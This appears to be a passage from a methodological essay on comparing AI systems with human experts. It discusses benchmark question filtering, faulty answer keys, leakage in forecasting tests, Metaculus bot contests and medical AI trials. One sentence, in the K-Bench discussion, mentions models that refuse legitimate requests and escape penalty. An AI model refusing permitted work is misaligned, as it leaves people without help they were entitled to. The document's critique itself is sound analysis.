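The most likely remaining explanations are the kind of work and the kind of file. They are hard to separate, since a 3D modelling job always ends in a 3D file. The few successes at launch were mostly in audio, images, report writing and code for interactive charts, which fits this account. GDPval's results fit it too. GPT-5 was the strongest model on plain text, while Claude was ahead on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides, and GPT-5 lost mainly through formatting errors. More than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had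 egregious faults. After OpenAI told it to convert its files to images and inspect them, the squares disappeared, the PowerPoint figure fell to 64% and its win rate rose by 5 points. A model that struggled to check a slide was unlikely to do well on a test full of animations. But the occupations in GDPval that produce text also differ from those that produce slides, so the file format may not be the cause there.

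The software around the models may also be a cause. OpenAI ran Claude through its consumer app to get its newest file-making features, while the freelance test used other tools. GPT-5 passed four freelance projects with a command-line tool and two with a simulated desktop, but these numbers are too small to show whether the choice of tool mattered.

The two tests can still rank models differently. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5.2 scores 41.3%, nearly double Claude Opus 5.5's 21.3%. On Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, Opus 5.5 is slightly ahead, with 1866 points to 1830, although the intervals overlap. A company deciding whether a model can do its work should look at the test whose tasks resemble that work rather than average the two scores, since the average wouldn't correspond to any actual job.

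### How would a second professional score?

The AI's 41.3% score would mean it is less than half as good as a freelancer only if another freelancer would pass every project, and nobody has tested this. The team kept a project only if the original freelancer's work would satisfy a reasonable client, which excluded botched and abandoned jobs and gave the human side a perfect record. If an equally skilled freelancer, given the same brief, would match the original on, say, 70% of projects, an AI at 41.3% would be well over halfway to parity.

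GDPval has a milder version of the problem. The people who produced its human deliverables also wrote the tasks, and knew exactly what they had in mind. But other experts graded the deliverables using their own judgement, so a task writer's private idea of a good answer counted only if the graders shared it.

*EuroExec* (2026), by Arnal, Denfir and colleagues at the company Sovrano AI, made the question writer's idea of a good answer part of the score. Forty-seven experts wrote 413 questions about business decisions in Europe, such as whether the head of a German grocery chain should expand into Italy. For each question, the writer also listed five to ten points that a good answer should cover. Two other experts graded every answer without knowing its source. They marked it against the checklist, scored it from 1 to 5 on five general qualities such as reasoning, and ranked it against the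 other answers. An answer "solved" a question if it met at least 60% of the checklist and averaged at least 3 on the general qualities.

Fable 5 solved 56.9% of the questions and GPT-5.5 solved 51.3%. The human experts solved 92.4%, but that figure covers only 33 questions, on which the models did worse than usual.

| On the same 33 questions | Human experts | Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
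| Solved | 92.4% | 39.4% | 33.3% |
| Checklist points met | 94.9% | 54.8% | 51.0% |
| General qualities (out of 5) | 4.33 | 4.04 | 3.80 |
| Ranked first | 74.2% | 9.1% | 6.1% |

The like-for-like gap between the experts and Fable 5 is therefore 53 points, rather than the 35 implied by the main results. The comparison is also less fair than it looks, because the people who wrote the 33 human answers had already written the questions and the points on which graders would mark the answers.

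The models had to guess the points on the checklist, and the team rejected any question that gave them away. In the grocery example, the model had to write a one-page memo recommending one of three options. The checklist includes the change in the whole group's labour costs and a breakdown of spending for each of the five years. The model response printed in the paper makes a clear case for one option but meets only about two of the eight points. A second human consultant might have missed many of them too. Suppose two equally good consultants each raise eight sensible points about a problem, four of them the same. If one of them writes the checklist, that consultant scores 100% and the other scores 50%, which is a fail.

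The selection of questions worked against the models as well. Before accepting a question, the team had a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, answer it five times. If those answers met more than 60% of the checklist on average, which is also the pass mark in the final test, the question's author had to rewrite the question, the checklist or both. This took about 30 attempts per question. The team applied no such filter to human answers. Stronger models can still pass, and Fable 5 often did, but the "near 50%" result partly reflects the rewriting of questions and checklists until a model failed.

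These problems probably explain part of the experts' lead, but not all of it. The experts led Fable 5 by only 0.29 points out of 5 on the general qualities, which don't depend directly on the checklist. Graders still ranked the human answer first 74% of the time, which is strong evidence that they found something in it that the models' answers lacked. But the graders could see the checklist and their rankings followed it fairly closely, so the rankings aren't an independent check.

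A better human baseline would come from experts who see only the question, as the models did. Arnal and colleagues already had 47 experts under contract and spent more than 4,000 hours on grading. Asking a different expert to answer each of the 33 questions would have added little work and shown how much of the 92.4% came from knowing the checklist.

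## Expert checks of test cases and answer keys

EuroExec rewrote its questions until a weaker model failed them, which helped determine how low the models would score. Every comparison study similarly has to choose which cases to include and which answers to count as correct. Either choice can change the result a lot, even if the AI and the experts stay the same.

### How often an alarm is right

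The table shows how a program with 87% sensitivity and 92.5% specificity, the pooled figures that Liu and colleagues found for deep learning, would do on 1,000 people at two disease rates. The first rate is 44%, the median in the test sets that Nagendran and colleagues reviewed, and the second is 1%, which a screening clinic might see.

| | 44% have the disease | 1% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
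| People with the disease | 440 | 10 |
| Correctly flagged | 383 | 9 |
| People without the disease | 560 | 990 |
| Wrongly flagged | 42 | 74 |
| Share of flags that are right | 90.1% | 10.5% |

The program is equally good in both columns, but the share of its alarms that are correct falls from nine in ten in the first to one in ten in the second. For the health professionals in the same pooled studies, the share would fall from 88% to 8%. The rarity of a disease therefore doesn't by itself put either the program or the professionals ahead. But it can make a tool that looked impressive in a study useless in a clinic, and Nagendran and colleagues warn that an unacceptable number of false positives may not be apparent until the tool is in clinical use.

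Researchers have a good reason to add diseased cases. At a disease rate of 1%, the median test set of 337 cases would include only three or four positives, far too few to estimate sensitivity. Getting the 148 positives that a 44% rate provides would take nearly 15,000 cases. If a study reports sensitivity and specificity, a clinic can redo the calculation with its own disease rate, but the result will be wrong if the added cases were unusually obvious.

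Repeating a case can distort a result too. *Benchmark bickering*, by the epidemiologist Kucharski, describes a 2026 study that led to headlines about ChatGPT Health underestimating 52% of emergencies. A member of OpenAI's health team replied that the errors came from only two clinical scenarios, and about 85% of them from one. If a model misjudges one scenario, the overall error rate depends heavily on how many versions of it the researchers included. OpenAI also objected that the model had to choose an answer after a single message. When OpenAI reran the cases without that rule, the model asked for more information in over 80% of the worrying ones. This is OpenAI's account of its own product, and a model that asks for more information has not yet sent the patient to hospital.

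### Questions chosen for their answers

Developers of tests for frontier AI often keep only questions with one short answer that software can check. This tends to overstate models' abilities, because it leaves out work where the hard part is deciding what a good answer would be. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a test from OpenAI, includes both olympiad-style problems with a single answer and open-ended research tasks. GPT-5.2, the best model tested, scored 77% on the olympiad-style problems and 25% on the research tasks.

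Checkability explains only part of that gap. The research tasks were meant to take a scientist at least three to five hours, and the team expected imperfect grading to lower scores on them. But the need for checkable answers also affected the choice of subjects. The olympiad set has more physics and chemistry than biology because questions that end in a number or an expression are easier to write in those fields.

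Keeping only the questions that current models fail has the opposite effect. The best-known example is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built with nearly 1,000 outside experts. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) reports that contributors tried their questions on several leading models, and only those the models failed went on to human review. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions, from which the organisers chose a public set of 2,500. GPT-4o then scored 2.7%. The paper acknowledges that the low scores are "partially by design", but also presents them as evidence of a marked gap between models and human experts.

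This kind of filter can make equally able test-takers score differently. Suppose a model and a physicist can each answer 800 of the same 1,000 questions, and their mistakes are unrelated. If a test keeps only the 200 questions that the model missed, the model scores 0% and the physicist about 80%. The penalty is largest for the models used to filter the questions. Wang and colleagues, who discarded or rewrote questions that OpenAI's internal models got right, expect their test to be biased against those models. Newer models are less affected, and GPT-5 reached 25.3% on HLE, although its developers could have seen the public questions by then.

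Discarding cases that a model refuses to answer is a less obvious filter. *K-Bench* (2026), which tests models on requests that scientists had made to an AI agent, left out 22 sessions because at least one model had refused them. This meant all the models faced the same tasks, but a model that often refuses legitimate requests was not penalized for it.

Keeping only the questions a model fails also raises the share with wrong answer keys. When a model's answer differs from the key, the question may be hard or the key may be wrong, and the filter keeps the question either way. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 questions, 50 have wrong keys and a model correctly answers 90% of the other 950. The filter keeps the 95 it misses and probably nearly all of the 50 with wrong keys. About 34% of the questions in the resulting test have wrong keys, compared with 5% in the original pool.

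The reviewers meant to catch these errors in HLE spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check it fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research tools, concluded that about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers were incorrect or misleading. Scale AI later checked a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions and found an expert disagreement rate of about 18%. Even at the lower rate, a model would have difficulty scoring above the low eighties on those questions through correct answers alone.

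### When the experts' answer is wrong

An answer key is a reference standard. If it comes from experts, a program loses a mark whenever it is right and they are wrong. As the program improves, the experts' mistakes account for a larger share of its apparent errors.

Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, devised a way to compare a model with people using only their rates of agreement, when nobody knows the right answers. Suppose three radiologists label 1,000 films and any two of them agree on 800. Two readers who are both right must agree, so frequent disagreement limits how accurate they can be on average. If each is right on a share p of the films, and one being right doesn't make another less likely to be right, then two readers are both right on at least p × p of the films, which can't be more than the 80% on which they agree.

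To allow for readers who differ in accuracy, the formula averages over all nine pairings of the three readers, including each reader's perfect agreement with themselves, and takes the square root:

√((3 × 1 + 6 × 0.8) / 9) = √0.867 ≈ 0.93

The average radiologist is therefore right on at most 93% of the films. Suppose a program matches the majority label on 950 films. An ordinary benchmark would count the other 50 as errors, but on some of them the majority may be wrong and the program right. Xu and colleagues assume that when the majority is wrong, the program is more likely to give the right label than any particular wrong one. Under that assumption, the program's true accuracy is at least 95%, higher than the average radiologist's.

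That assumption can fail if the program has learned from the radiologists' own reports. If two of them misread a film and the third reads it correctly, a program that has learned the common mistake gets credit for agreeing with the two. Xu and colleagues' assumptions held when they checked them on pictures of coloured shapes, where the right answer was known. They then applied the method to language tests where the right answer was not known. They were 99.99% confident that a 2020 model that judged whether one sentence follows from another beat the average annotator, but only 62% confident for one that judged whether reviews were positive or negative. The people in those tests were ordinary annotators, so neither result is about experts. Xu and colleagues advise collecting a small set of reliable answers where possible.

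### Re-grading six physics benchmarks

Physicists have since done this on a larger scale. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a Yale-led study published in September, examined six benchmarks on which leading models appeared to struggle. On four of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol attempted 502 questions, and PhD students reviewed the 250 it had apparently failed. On the other two, specialists reviewed questions whether or not the model had passed them, covering all 50 in CMT-Benchmark, which is about condensed matter theory, and 56 of the 70 in CritPt.

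The reviewers found 19 real model errors, 95 correct answers that the grading software had rejected, and 194 faulty questions or answer keys.

| Benchmark | Reviewed | Faulty question or key | Correct answer rejected | Model error | Repaired | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 | 0 | 13 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 | 0 | 26 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 18 |
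| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 86 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 30 | Unknown | 2 | 29 | 1 |
| CritPt | 56 | 21 | Unknown | 5 | 19 | 2 |

Some of the faults are obvious once someone checks. A PHYBench question asks for the tension in a rope, and the key is √6P/18. GPT-5.6-Sol gave the equivalent answer P/(3√6) but scored zero. In an HLE question about the angles between stars, the key is −√2, which is impossible because the question asks for a ratio of two non-negative numbers. The model's answer, 2 − √2, was right. A PRISM-Physics question asks how long an electron took to reach a detector but gives neither its speed nor the distance.

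Other faults take a specialist to notice. One CritPt problem requires calculating the energy of a magnetic system but does not specify which of two common conventions applies, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four. The reviewer fixed it by writing out the equation. At least 43% of the HLE physics questions had faults, as one would expect from a test that kept only questions models had failed.

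When models really were wrong, they had often failed to answer the question asked. In one case, GPT-5.6-Sol found the three correct numbers in all four attempts but added their reciprocals instead of the numbers themselves.

### Did dropping questions raise the scores?

After these corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol scored close to 90% on every benchmark except HLE-Physics. But the team had dropped 146 questions, and on four benchmarks it dropped only questions that this model had failed, which by itself raises the model's score.

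Dropping questions could have raised the HLE-Physics score to at most 82% without any improvement in grading. The original score of 47.3% on 202 questions amounts to about 95.5 correct answers, and the 82% assumes that all of them were among the 116 questions that remained. The last column of the table gives this maximum for each benchmark. For CritPt, it also allows for the 14 questions that no one reviewed.

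| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions after | Score before | Score after | Most that dropping alone could give |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 | 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% | 30% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% | 18% |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% | 100% |
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% | 82% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% | 62% |
| CritPt | 70 | 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% | 42% |

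Dropping questions could therefore account for the whole rise on HLE-Physics and UGPhysics. HLE's creators had kept questions that models failed, but GPT-5.6-Sol had already passed 104 of the 116 HLE questions left after the audit when the team was choosing what to review.

The new HLE score may still be closer to the truth than the old one. Failing a question with a wrong key is not evidence against a model, so removing the question is better than counting it as a failure. But nobody checked the 104 questions the model had passed. If 30 of them were also faulty and the model got credit for all 30, removing them would lower the score from 79% to about 71%. Faulty questions may also be harder than average, in which case removing them makes the test easier. Ansari and colleagues reply that the model often solved the dropped questions correctly and lost the mark because of the key.

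On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, dropping questions explains very little of the rise in scores. Most of it came from replacing rule-based graders with a language model that recognises equivalent answers. The physicists' verdicts support the new scores, which a lenient grader could have inflated. On PHYBench, the physicists accepted 40 answers that the software had rejected. Adding the 44 that the software had accepted gives correct answers to 84 of the 87 remaining questions, although the tested model had up to five attempts at each.

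CMT-Benchmark provides the clearest evidence about faulty test materials. The team used the same grader before and after the 29 repairs and dropped only one question, so apart from chance variation between runs, nearly all of the 26-point rise must come from the repairs.

The CritPt result is harder to interpret because the official answers are secret and the reviewers had to work out their own. Against those answers, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 reviewed questions before any repairs. Even if it had failed all 14 of the others, it would have scored 66% on the full set, about twice the 32.3% that Artificial Analysis had reported. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in evaluation. The official grading may have been too strict, or the new answers may have been wrong, and nobody can tell which without the official key. Anthropic also had experts correct CritPt,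 and its Fable 5.1 model scored 88.4% on that version. This gives some support to the reviewers' result, though it comes from another company that sells its own model.

### How reliable were the reviewers?

The physicists who reviewed the questions can also make mistakes. On the first four benchmarks, two people reviewed 196 of the questions and disagreed on 56, which a third person then reviewed. In 22 of the disagreements, only one of the two reviewers attributed the error to the model. The remaining 54 questions had a single reviewer, as did every question on CMT-Benchmark and CritPt. Reviewer errors at this rate could change a corrected score by several points, but could hardly raise the number of model errors from 19 out of 308 to a majority.

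A greater concern is that AI may have influenced the verdicts. On the first four benchmarks, reviewers saw a preliminary review written by an AI. On the other two, they could use AI tools as long as they verified the results themselves. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024), a set of quality criteria for AI benchmarks, cites a rule from bioinformatics that the methods under test should not help to create the reference answers. If a reviewer accepts an AI's mistaken derivation, a model that makes the same mistake will get credit for it. Shared errors of this kind would also defeat the method of Xu and colleagues. Comparing these answers with some that physicists worked out without any AI would show how often reviewers accepted such mistakes.

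### Measuring the direction of the error

Almost every correction in the physics study favoured the models, partly because on four benchmarks the reviewers checked only answers marked wrong, so they could not find wrong answers that had been marked right.

CMT-Benchmark, where specialists reviewed every question, shows roughly what a review can miss if it skips the questions a model passed. Only 20 of its 50 questions were sound, yet GPT-5.6-Sol's original score was equivalent to 30.5 correct answers, so at least 10.5 marks must have come from faulty questions. The model may have deserved some of these marks, for instance by correctly guessing a missing assumption, and gained others by matching a wrong answer key. The same is probably true of the 252 questions it passed on the other four benchmarks. Reviewing a random sample of 50 of them would have given a rough estimate of how many marks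 the model had gained unfairly.

Faults in a test can also change which system appears to be better. On PHYBench, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro originally led GPT-5.6-Sol by 46.5% to 26.5%. After the corrections, both scored about 90%, so the 20-point lead came mostly from the grading software and the faulty questions. Such faults could also distort a comparison with people, but no physicists took the corrected tests in the physics study.

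The corrected scores also apply only to problems with a definite final answer. Ansari and colleagues gave GPT-based agents several open problems in theoretical physics, and the agents did not fully solve any of them.

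## Tests on events whose outcome is not yet known

In a retrospective study, the answers exist before the test, so even correct answers can reach the AI or influence the researchers in ways that are hard to trace. Only nine of the 81 imaging studies that Nagendran and colleagues reviewed were prospective. The problem is clearest in forecasting, because a forecast is useless as a test if the forecaster has already seen the result.

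### How later knowledge gets into old data

A model tested on old questions may have seen the answers in training, or it may find them through a search engine. The answers can also influence the researchers' choices. If a team tries a dozen prompts on old questions and keeps the one that scores best, part of that prompt's lead will be luck.

Old records can also contain traces of what happened later. Suppose a hospital uses past notes to test whether a program can predict which pneumonia patients will need intensive care. If staff edited the notes at discharge, a phrase such as "before her transfer" reveals the outcome, even if the hospital deleted the recorded outcome.

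A forecaster can sometimes deduce the answer to a question from its wording and the fact that it has already been settled. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hypothetical question, asked in 2021, about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster who knows in 2025 that the question already has an answer can deduce that it is "no" without knowing anything about her health. At least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset, and at least 10% in another, allowed shortcuts of this kind.

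Researchers often check for memorised answers, as Brodeur and colleagues did, by testing whether a model's scores drop on questions from after its training cutoff, the date on which its training data end. This comparison can't detect the other problems, because a search engine can return answers to new questions as easily as to old ones, a lucky choice of prompt can raise both scores, and edited notes can reveal outcomes from any year. Scores can also drop because the newer questions are harder, so it helps to have human scores for both sets.

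The comparison also depends on the cutoff date being right. OpenAI gives GPT-4o's cutoff as October 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told the model that its cutoff was November, it gave 15 November as the date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. They acknowledge that this could have been a guess, since newspapers had discussed such a meeting in October. If a stated cutoff is too early, some memorised questions will count as new, and the drop that would have revealed memorisation will shrink or disappear.

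### The "superhuman" forecaster of 2024

In *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (September 2024), Phan, Zeng and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety announced a bot called FiveThirtyNine. They built it by giving GPT-4o instructions and access to news articles, and tested it on 177 past questions from Metaculus, a website where people put probabilities on future events. The bot's accuracy was 87.7% and the Metaculus crowd's was 87.0%, a difference of about one question.

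Phan and colleagues called the bot superhuman because it matched the crowd, and crowds of experienced forecasters usually beat individuals. The second point has good support. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the crowd's combined forecast has ranked in the site's top ten over every two-year period since 2016. The claim therefore depended on whether the bot had matched the crowd without using information from after the forecast date.

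The team relied on GPT-4o's October 2023 cutoff and on a search filter that was supposed to exclude later articles. In *AI forecasting bots incoming*, a LessWrong forum discussion of the announcement, a reader searched Google for one of the team's own examples, whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024, and limited the results to pages from before October 2023. The top result was an article dated August 2022 that contained updates from April 2024. The reader later found that the bot's code checked for a label showing when an article was last updated, but doubted that such labels were reliable.

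The writer Gwern Branwen raised the subtler objection that even an unedited archive can leak later information, because today's search engine ranks the results. Articles that predicted an event correctly may rank higher once it has happened. Paleka and colleagues later found evidence consistent with this. When they searched for "wuhan" and limited the results to before December 2018, pages about the Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently, though the institute became famous only with the COVID-19 pandemic a year later.

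Danny Halawi, who had led work on another AI forecasting system, ran the bot's code on 324 questions that had opened after November 2023. He used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 70% for an event that happens scores 0.09. The bot averaged 0.195 and the crowd 0.141. A forecaster with no information who answered 50% to every question would score 0.25, so the bot's score was about halfway between that and the crowd's. Halawi also pointed out that GPT-4o could name the person who had become Speaker of the US House of Representatives in late October 2023, which was the subject of a question on Metaculus.

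His rerun is strong evidence against the claim, but it does not prove that leaks caused the original result. Like the original test, the rerun was retrospective and used the same search method, so leaks could still have helped the bot, yet it lost. The change of measure may explain some of the difference. The announcement does not define accuracy, but the term usually means the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%. By that measure, a forecast of 51% counts the same as one of 99%, so a bot can tie with a crowd that is much better at estimating probabilities.

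FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* adds that the bot beat the crowd only after its developers had adjusted its raw probabilities, and that the same adjustment might have improved the crowd's forecasts. FutureSearch sells AI forecasting and acknowledges that a simple superhuman bot would make much of its work obsolete. The article's best point is that another 2024 paper, which compared language models with a human crowd on 31 questions, used too wide a margin to show that they were equally good. That paper treated two groups as equal if their Brier scores differed by no more than 0.081. The crowd scored 0.19, and a forecaster who said 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is close enough to count as equal.

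Paleka and colleagues say they have no proof that these faults inflated any particular claim. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) provides better evidence on search engines than their hand-picked examples. It checked Google's date filter on 393 resolved questions and nearly 39,000 pages, and found pervasive leaks that substantially inflated the measured accuracy of forecasts.

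### Ten professionals against ten bots

In a live test, nobody can leak the outcome because it hasn't happened yet. Metaculus has run such tests since 2024. In early 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus chose for their record on the site, answered 99 of these questions, picked largely at random. Metaculus hid their forecasts so that the bots could not copy them.

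Each side's forecasts are combined into one, and on a yes-or-no question the team forecast is the median. The score is then

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened ÷ professionals' probability for what happened)

If the bots give an event a 60% chance and the professionals give it 50%, the bots score +18 if it happens and −22 if it doesn't. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

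| Round | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), and its interval is a rough calculation from the reported p-value of 0.935. At a gap of 20 points, the professionals typically gave a 61% chance to outcomes that the bots gave a 50% chance. At a gap of 0.26 points, the professionals' equivalent figure is 50.1%.

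This is a statistical tie. The summer interval is consistent with either team being about 6 points better, or 53% against 50%, but not with a gap close to that of spring 2025. Both teams answered the same questions in each round, so an easier set of questions can't account for the change.

### What choosing the best bots does

The top scores in a field of bots are partly due to luck, as are the best results in the pooled imaging studies. If 100 bots are equally good and their average scores vary only by luck, with a standard deviation of 4 points, the ten highest scorers will look about 7 points better than they are. If Metaculus had picked its bot team by results on the same questions the professionals answered, luck would have given the team this kind of lead.

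Metaculus instead ranks the bots on the questions that only bots answered, and the top ten form the team. A bot's luck on those questions should generally not carry over to the shared ones, though some could if one event, such as a war that moves oil prices, decides questions in both sets. Metaculus gives less weight to some related questions when it ranks the bots, which should reduce this problem.

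The method is fair, but the result applies only to a selected team of bots. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots in the summer round scored −12.08 against the professionals. Someone who picks a bot without checking its record should therefore not expect it to match the professionals. The professionals were also a selected group, so the tie is between the best forecasters on both sides.

Ranked individually, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten in summer, down from nine of the top ten in spring. There were 274 bots and only ten people, so a bot was much more likely to come first by luck. This result therefore favours the professionals more than the team score does. However, under the spring rules the professionals could see one another's forecasts and discuss each question, so their individual scores partly reflect teamwork.

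The professionals and the bots also worked under different conditions. In spring, the professionals had three days for each question, while the bots answered in the last hour and a half and could use the latest news. Some bots also had an advantage on questions whose answer had to be a whole number. They put all their probability on whole numbers by submitting precise curves through software, while people had to shape their curves by clicking on a screen. Metaculus changed the format of those questions when it discovered this.

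### First and second in the Metaculus Cup

In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and machines. No AI had won it before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). In the previous Cup, people came first and second and an AI from the company Preseen came third, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026). He judged people and AI to be in "a statistical dead heat", noting that the Cup has only about fifty questions and that luck plays a large part.

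de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, compares such results to exhibition matches, although he works with Preseen and had reason to make more of them. The Cup has no fixed human team, and a rank depends on who else enters and how much they take part. In spring 2026, one of Metaculus's own bots, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, came 33rd in a field of 1,130. *AI forecasting in 2026* points out that this put it in the top 3% of everyone but only 33rd of 54 among the most active forecasters. Bots also can't win prizes in the Cup, as Metaculus explains in its rules, so their developers and the human entrants may have different reasons to compete.

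Trying to win a contest can also lead to different answers than trying to be accurate. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who chose answers "to maximize my probability of winning". Suppose an election is equally likely to go either way, and its result decides ten other questions. A forecaster who gives honest probabilities hedges on all of them and finishes in the upper half. A gambler who treats the election as settled finishes near the top half the time and near the bottom the other half. With hundreds of entrants, some gambler is likely to finish near the top. Nobody has shown that the AI systems in the Cup gambled, but first place in a single season is weak evidence of being the best. It is better evidence that AI systems are now among the strongest entrants, which the contest between the two teams of ten also supports.

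### When the AI can see the human forecast

Even when a test asks about events whose outcome is still unknown, other people's expectations may be available. ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, takes some of its questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) reported its first results, in which expert forecasters clearly beat the best language model. By July 2026 the result had changed, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which compared AI with people who have exceptional records in earlier tournaments.

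Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replies that the top systems may only be combining market prices "with extra steps". It adds that answering some questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, takes a climate database more than judgement. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the answer because it sells forecasts by superforecasters, but it is possible to test whether the systems are only combining market prices.

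*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, compared forecasters with the market price they had been given. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did worse than the price, and none demonstrably beat it once the analysis allowed for the number of attempts. An AI system called Cassi and the median superforecaster came closest to beating it. The result therefore doesn't show that the AI is worse than the superforecasters, but on market questions an AI may be able to match them by doing little more than staying close to the price. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving everyone the price and scoring only the improvement on it, which is a good solution where the human forecasts can't be hidden.

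### Hurricane tracks in 2026

Hurricane forecasts can be checked within a week. The US National Hurricane Center predicts a storm's position up to five days ahead, and anyone can then measure how far off the prediction was. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), hurricane specialist Michael Lowry compared forecasts with what storms actually did in the 2026 season up to 6 September. Google DeepMind's model predicted storms' paths more accurately than the official forecasts, with errors up to 30% smaller at five days, and predicted storm strength about as well.

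The center's experts, the human side of this comparison, have used AI models since June 2025 and rank DeepMind's among their best tools, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). The result therefore suggests that they would have predicted storm paths better by following this one model more closely. That was easier to see in September than in June, when they had several good models and could not know which would do best.

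The number of forecasts also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The center updates its forecast for each storm several times a day, and an error in a model's prediction of the winds steering a storm may recur in every update, so a hundred forecasts of five storms are closer to five independent tests than to a hundred.

### Few questions and slow answers

A live test can show that a system predicted something nobody knew, which a test on past data can never quite do. It also forces researchers to commit themselves before they see the results. But it produces little data. With 99 questions, the spring 2026 contest had a margin of error of about 3.6 points either way. Reducing that to 1 point would take about 1,300 questions, or 13 contests of the same size. At three contests a year, that would take more than four years, and the models in the first contest would be long obsolete by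 then.

The need to wait for outcomes also limits what these tests can ask about. The spring questions were about events that would be decided within a few months, so the tie with professionals is not evidence about forecasts for the next decade.

A good forecast is also not enough for a good decision. De Neufville argues that decision makers can do little with the probability of one outcome, because they also need to know why the outcome is likely and what would change its probability. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, believes that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional questions, but lists conditional forecasts among the unsolved problems, such as how the chances of a stock market crash would change if the Democrats won the next election.

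Doctors routinely need conditional forecasts. A program might correctly put a patient's risk of respiratory failure at 30%, but her doctor has to judge whether moving her to intensive care would lower that risk. That requires a forecast of her risk if she is moved and another if she stays, and only one of them can be scored against an outcome.

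## Randomised trials with people using the system

A doctor who sends a patient to intensive care can't see how that patient would have done on the ward. A randomised trial addresses this problem by comparing two groups of patients that differ, apart from chance, only in the care they receive. It can also test what happens when people use an AI, which is a different question from the one the comparison studies address. Most randomised trials of AI therefore compare people who have the system with people who don't.

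### What random assignment adds

Suppose the hospital in the pneumonia example lets its radiologists consult the program when they like. After a year, they have found 90% of the pneumonias on films where they consulted it and 80% on the rest. The program may have helped, or the best radiologists may have used it most, or everyone may have skipped it late at night, when they were tired and would have missed more anyway. If a coin toss decides for each film whether the radiologist sees the program's opinion, neither skill nor tiredness can influence which films get it. Over enough films, the two groups will also be alike in ways nobody thought to check.

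Genin and Grote (2021), in *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI*, accept this advantage but warn that bias can enter after randomisation. Doctors without the AI may try harder because they know they are being compared with a machine. Doctors with it may be unusually alert while the tool is new and rely on it too much later. Small numbers of doctors are another problem. If researchers split six doctors evenly between two groups for a whole trial, the three most experienced have a one in ten chance of ending up in the same group. Genin and Grote prefer to randomise each pairing of doctor and patient, so that every doctor works both with and without the AI.

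Trials of software that spots polyps during a colonoscopy show how hard these biases are to remove. In an early trial that Nagendran and colleagues describe, doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 29% of patients with the software and 20% without it. The doctors knew which patients had the software, so the researchers ran a second trial in which the control group had a sham system that flagged bubbles and debris. Genin and Grote object that the sham system distracted doctors, so the comparison exaggerates the software's benefit.

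They also question the outcome measured, because many of the extra growths were tiny and it is debatable how much removing them prevents cancer. The detection rate is a surrogate outcome, which researchers measure because they expect improving it to lead to better health, but sometimes it doesn't.

### The cataract program in the clinic

The Chinese cataract trial is one of the few in which the AI replaced the doctors instead of assisting them. The program, CC-Cruiser, got 87% of diagnoses right, while the senior consultants got 99% right. With about 175 children in each group, the rough 95% confidence interval for this 12-point gap is 7 to 17 points.

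The program's advice on whether to operate was worse. Nagendran and colleagues report that it had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 44%, compared with 95% and 100% for the consultants. If surgery counts as the positive answer, the program recommended an operation in more than half of the cases that needed only follow-up.

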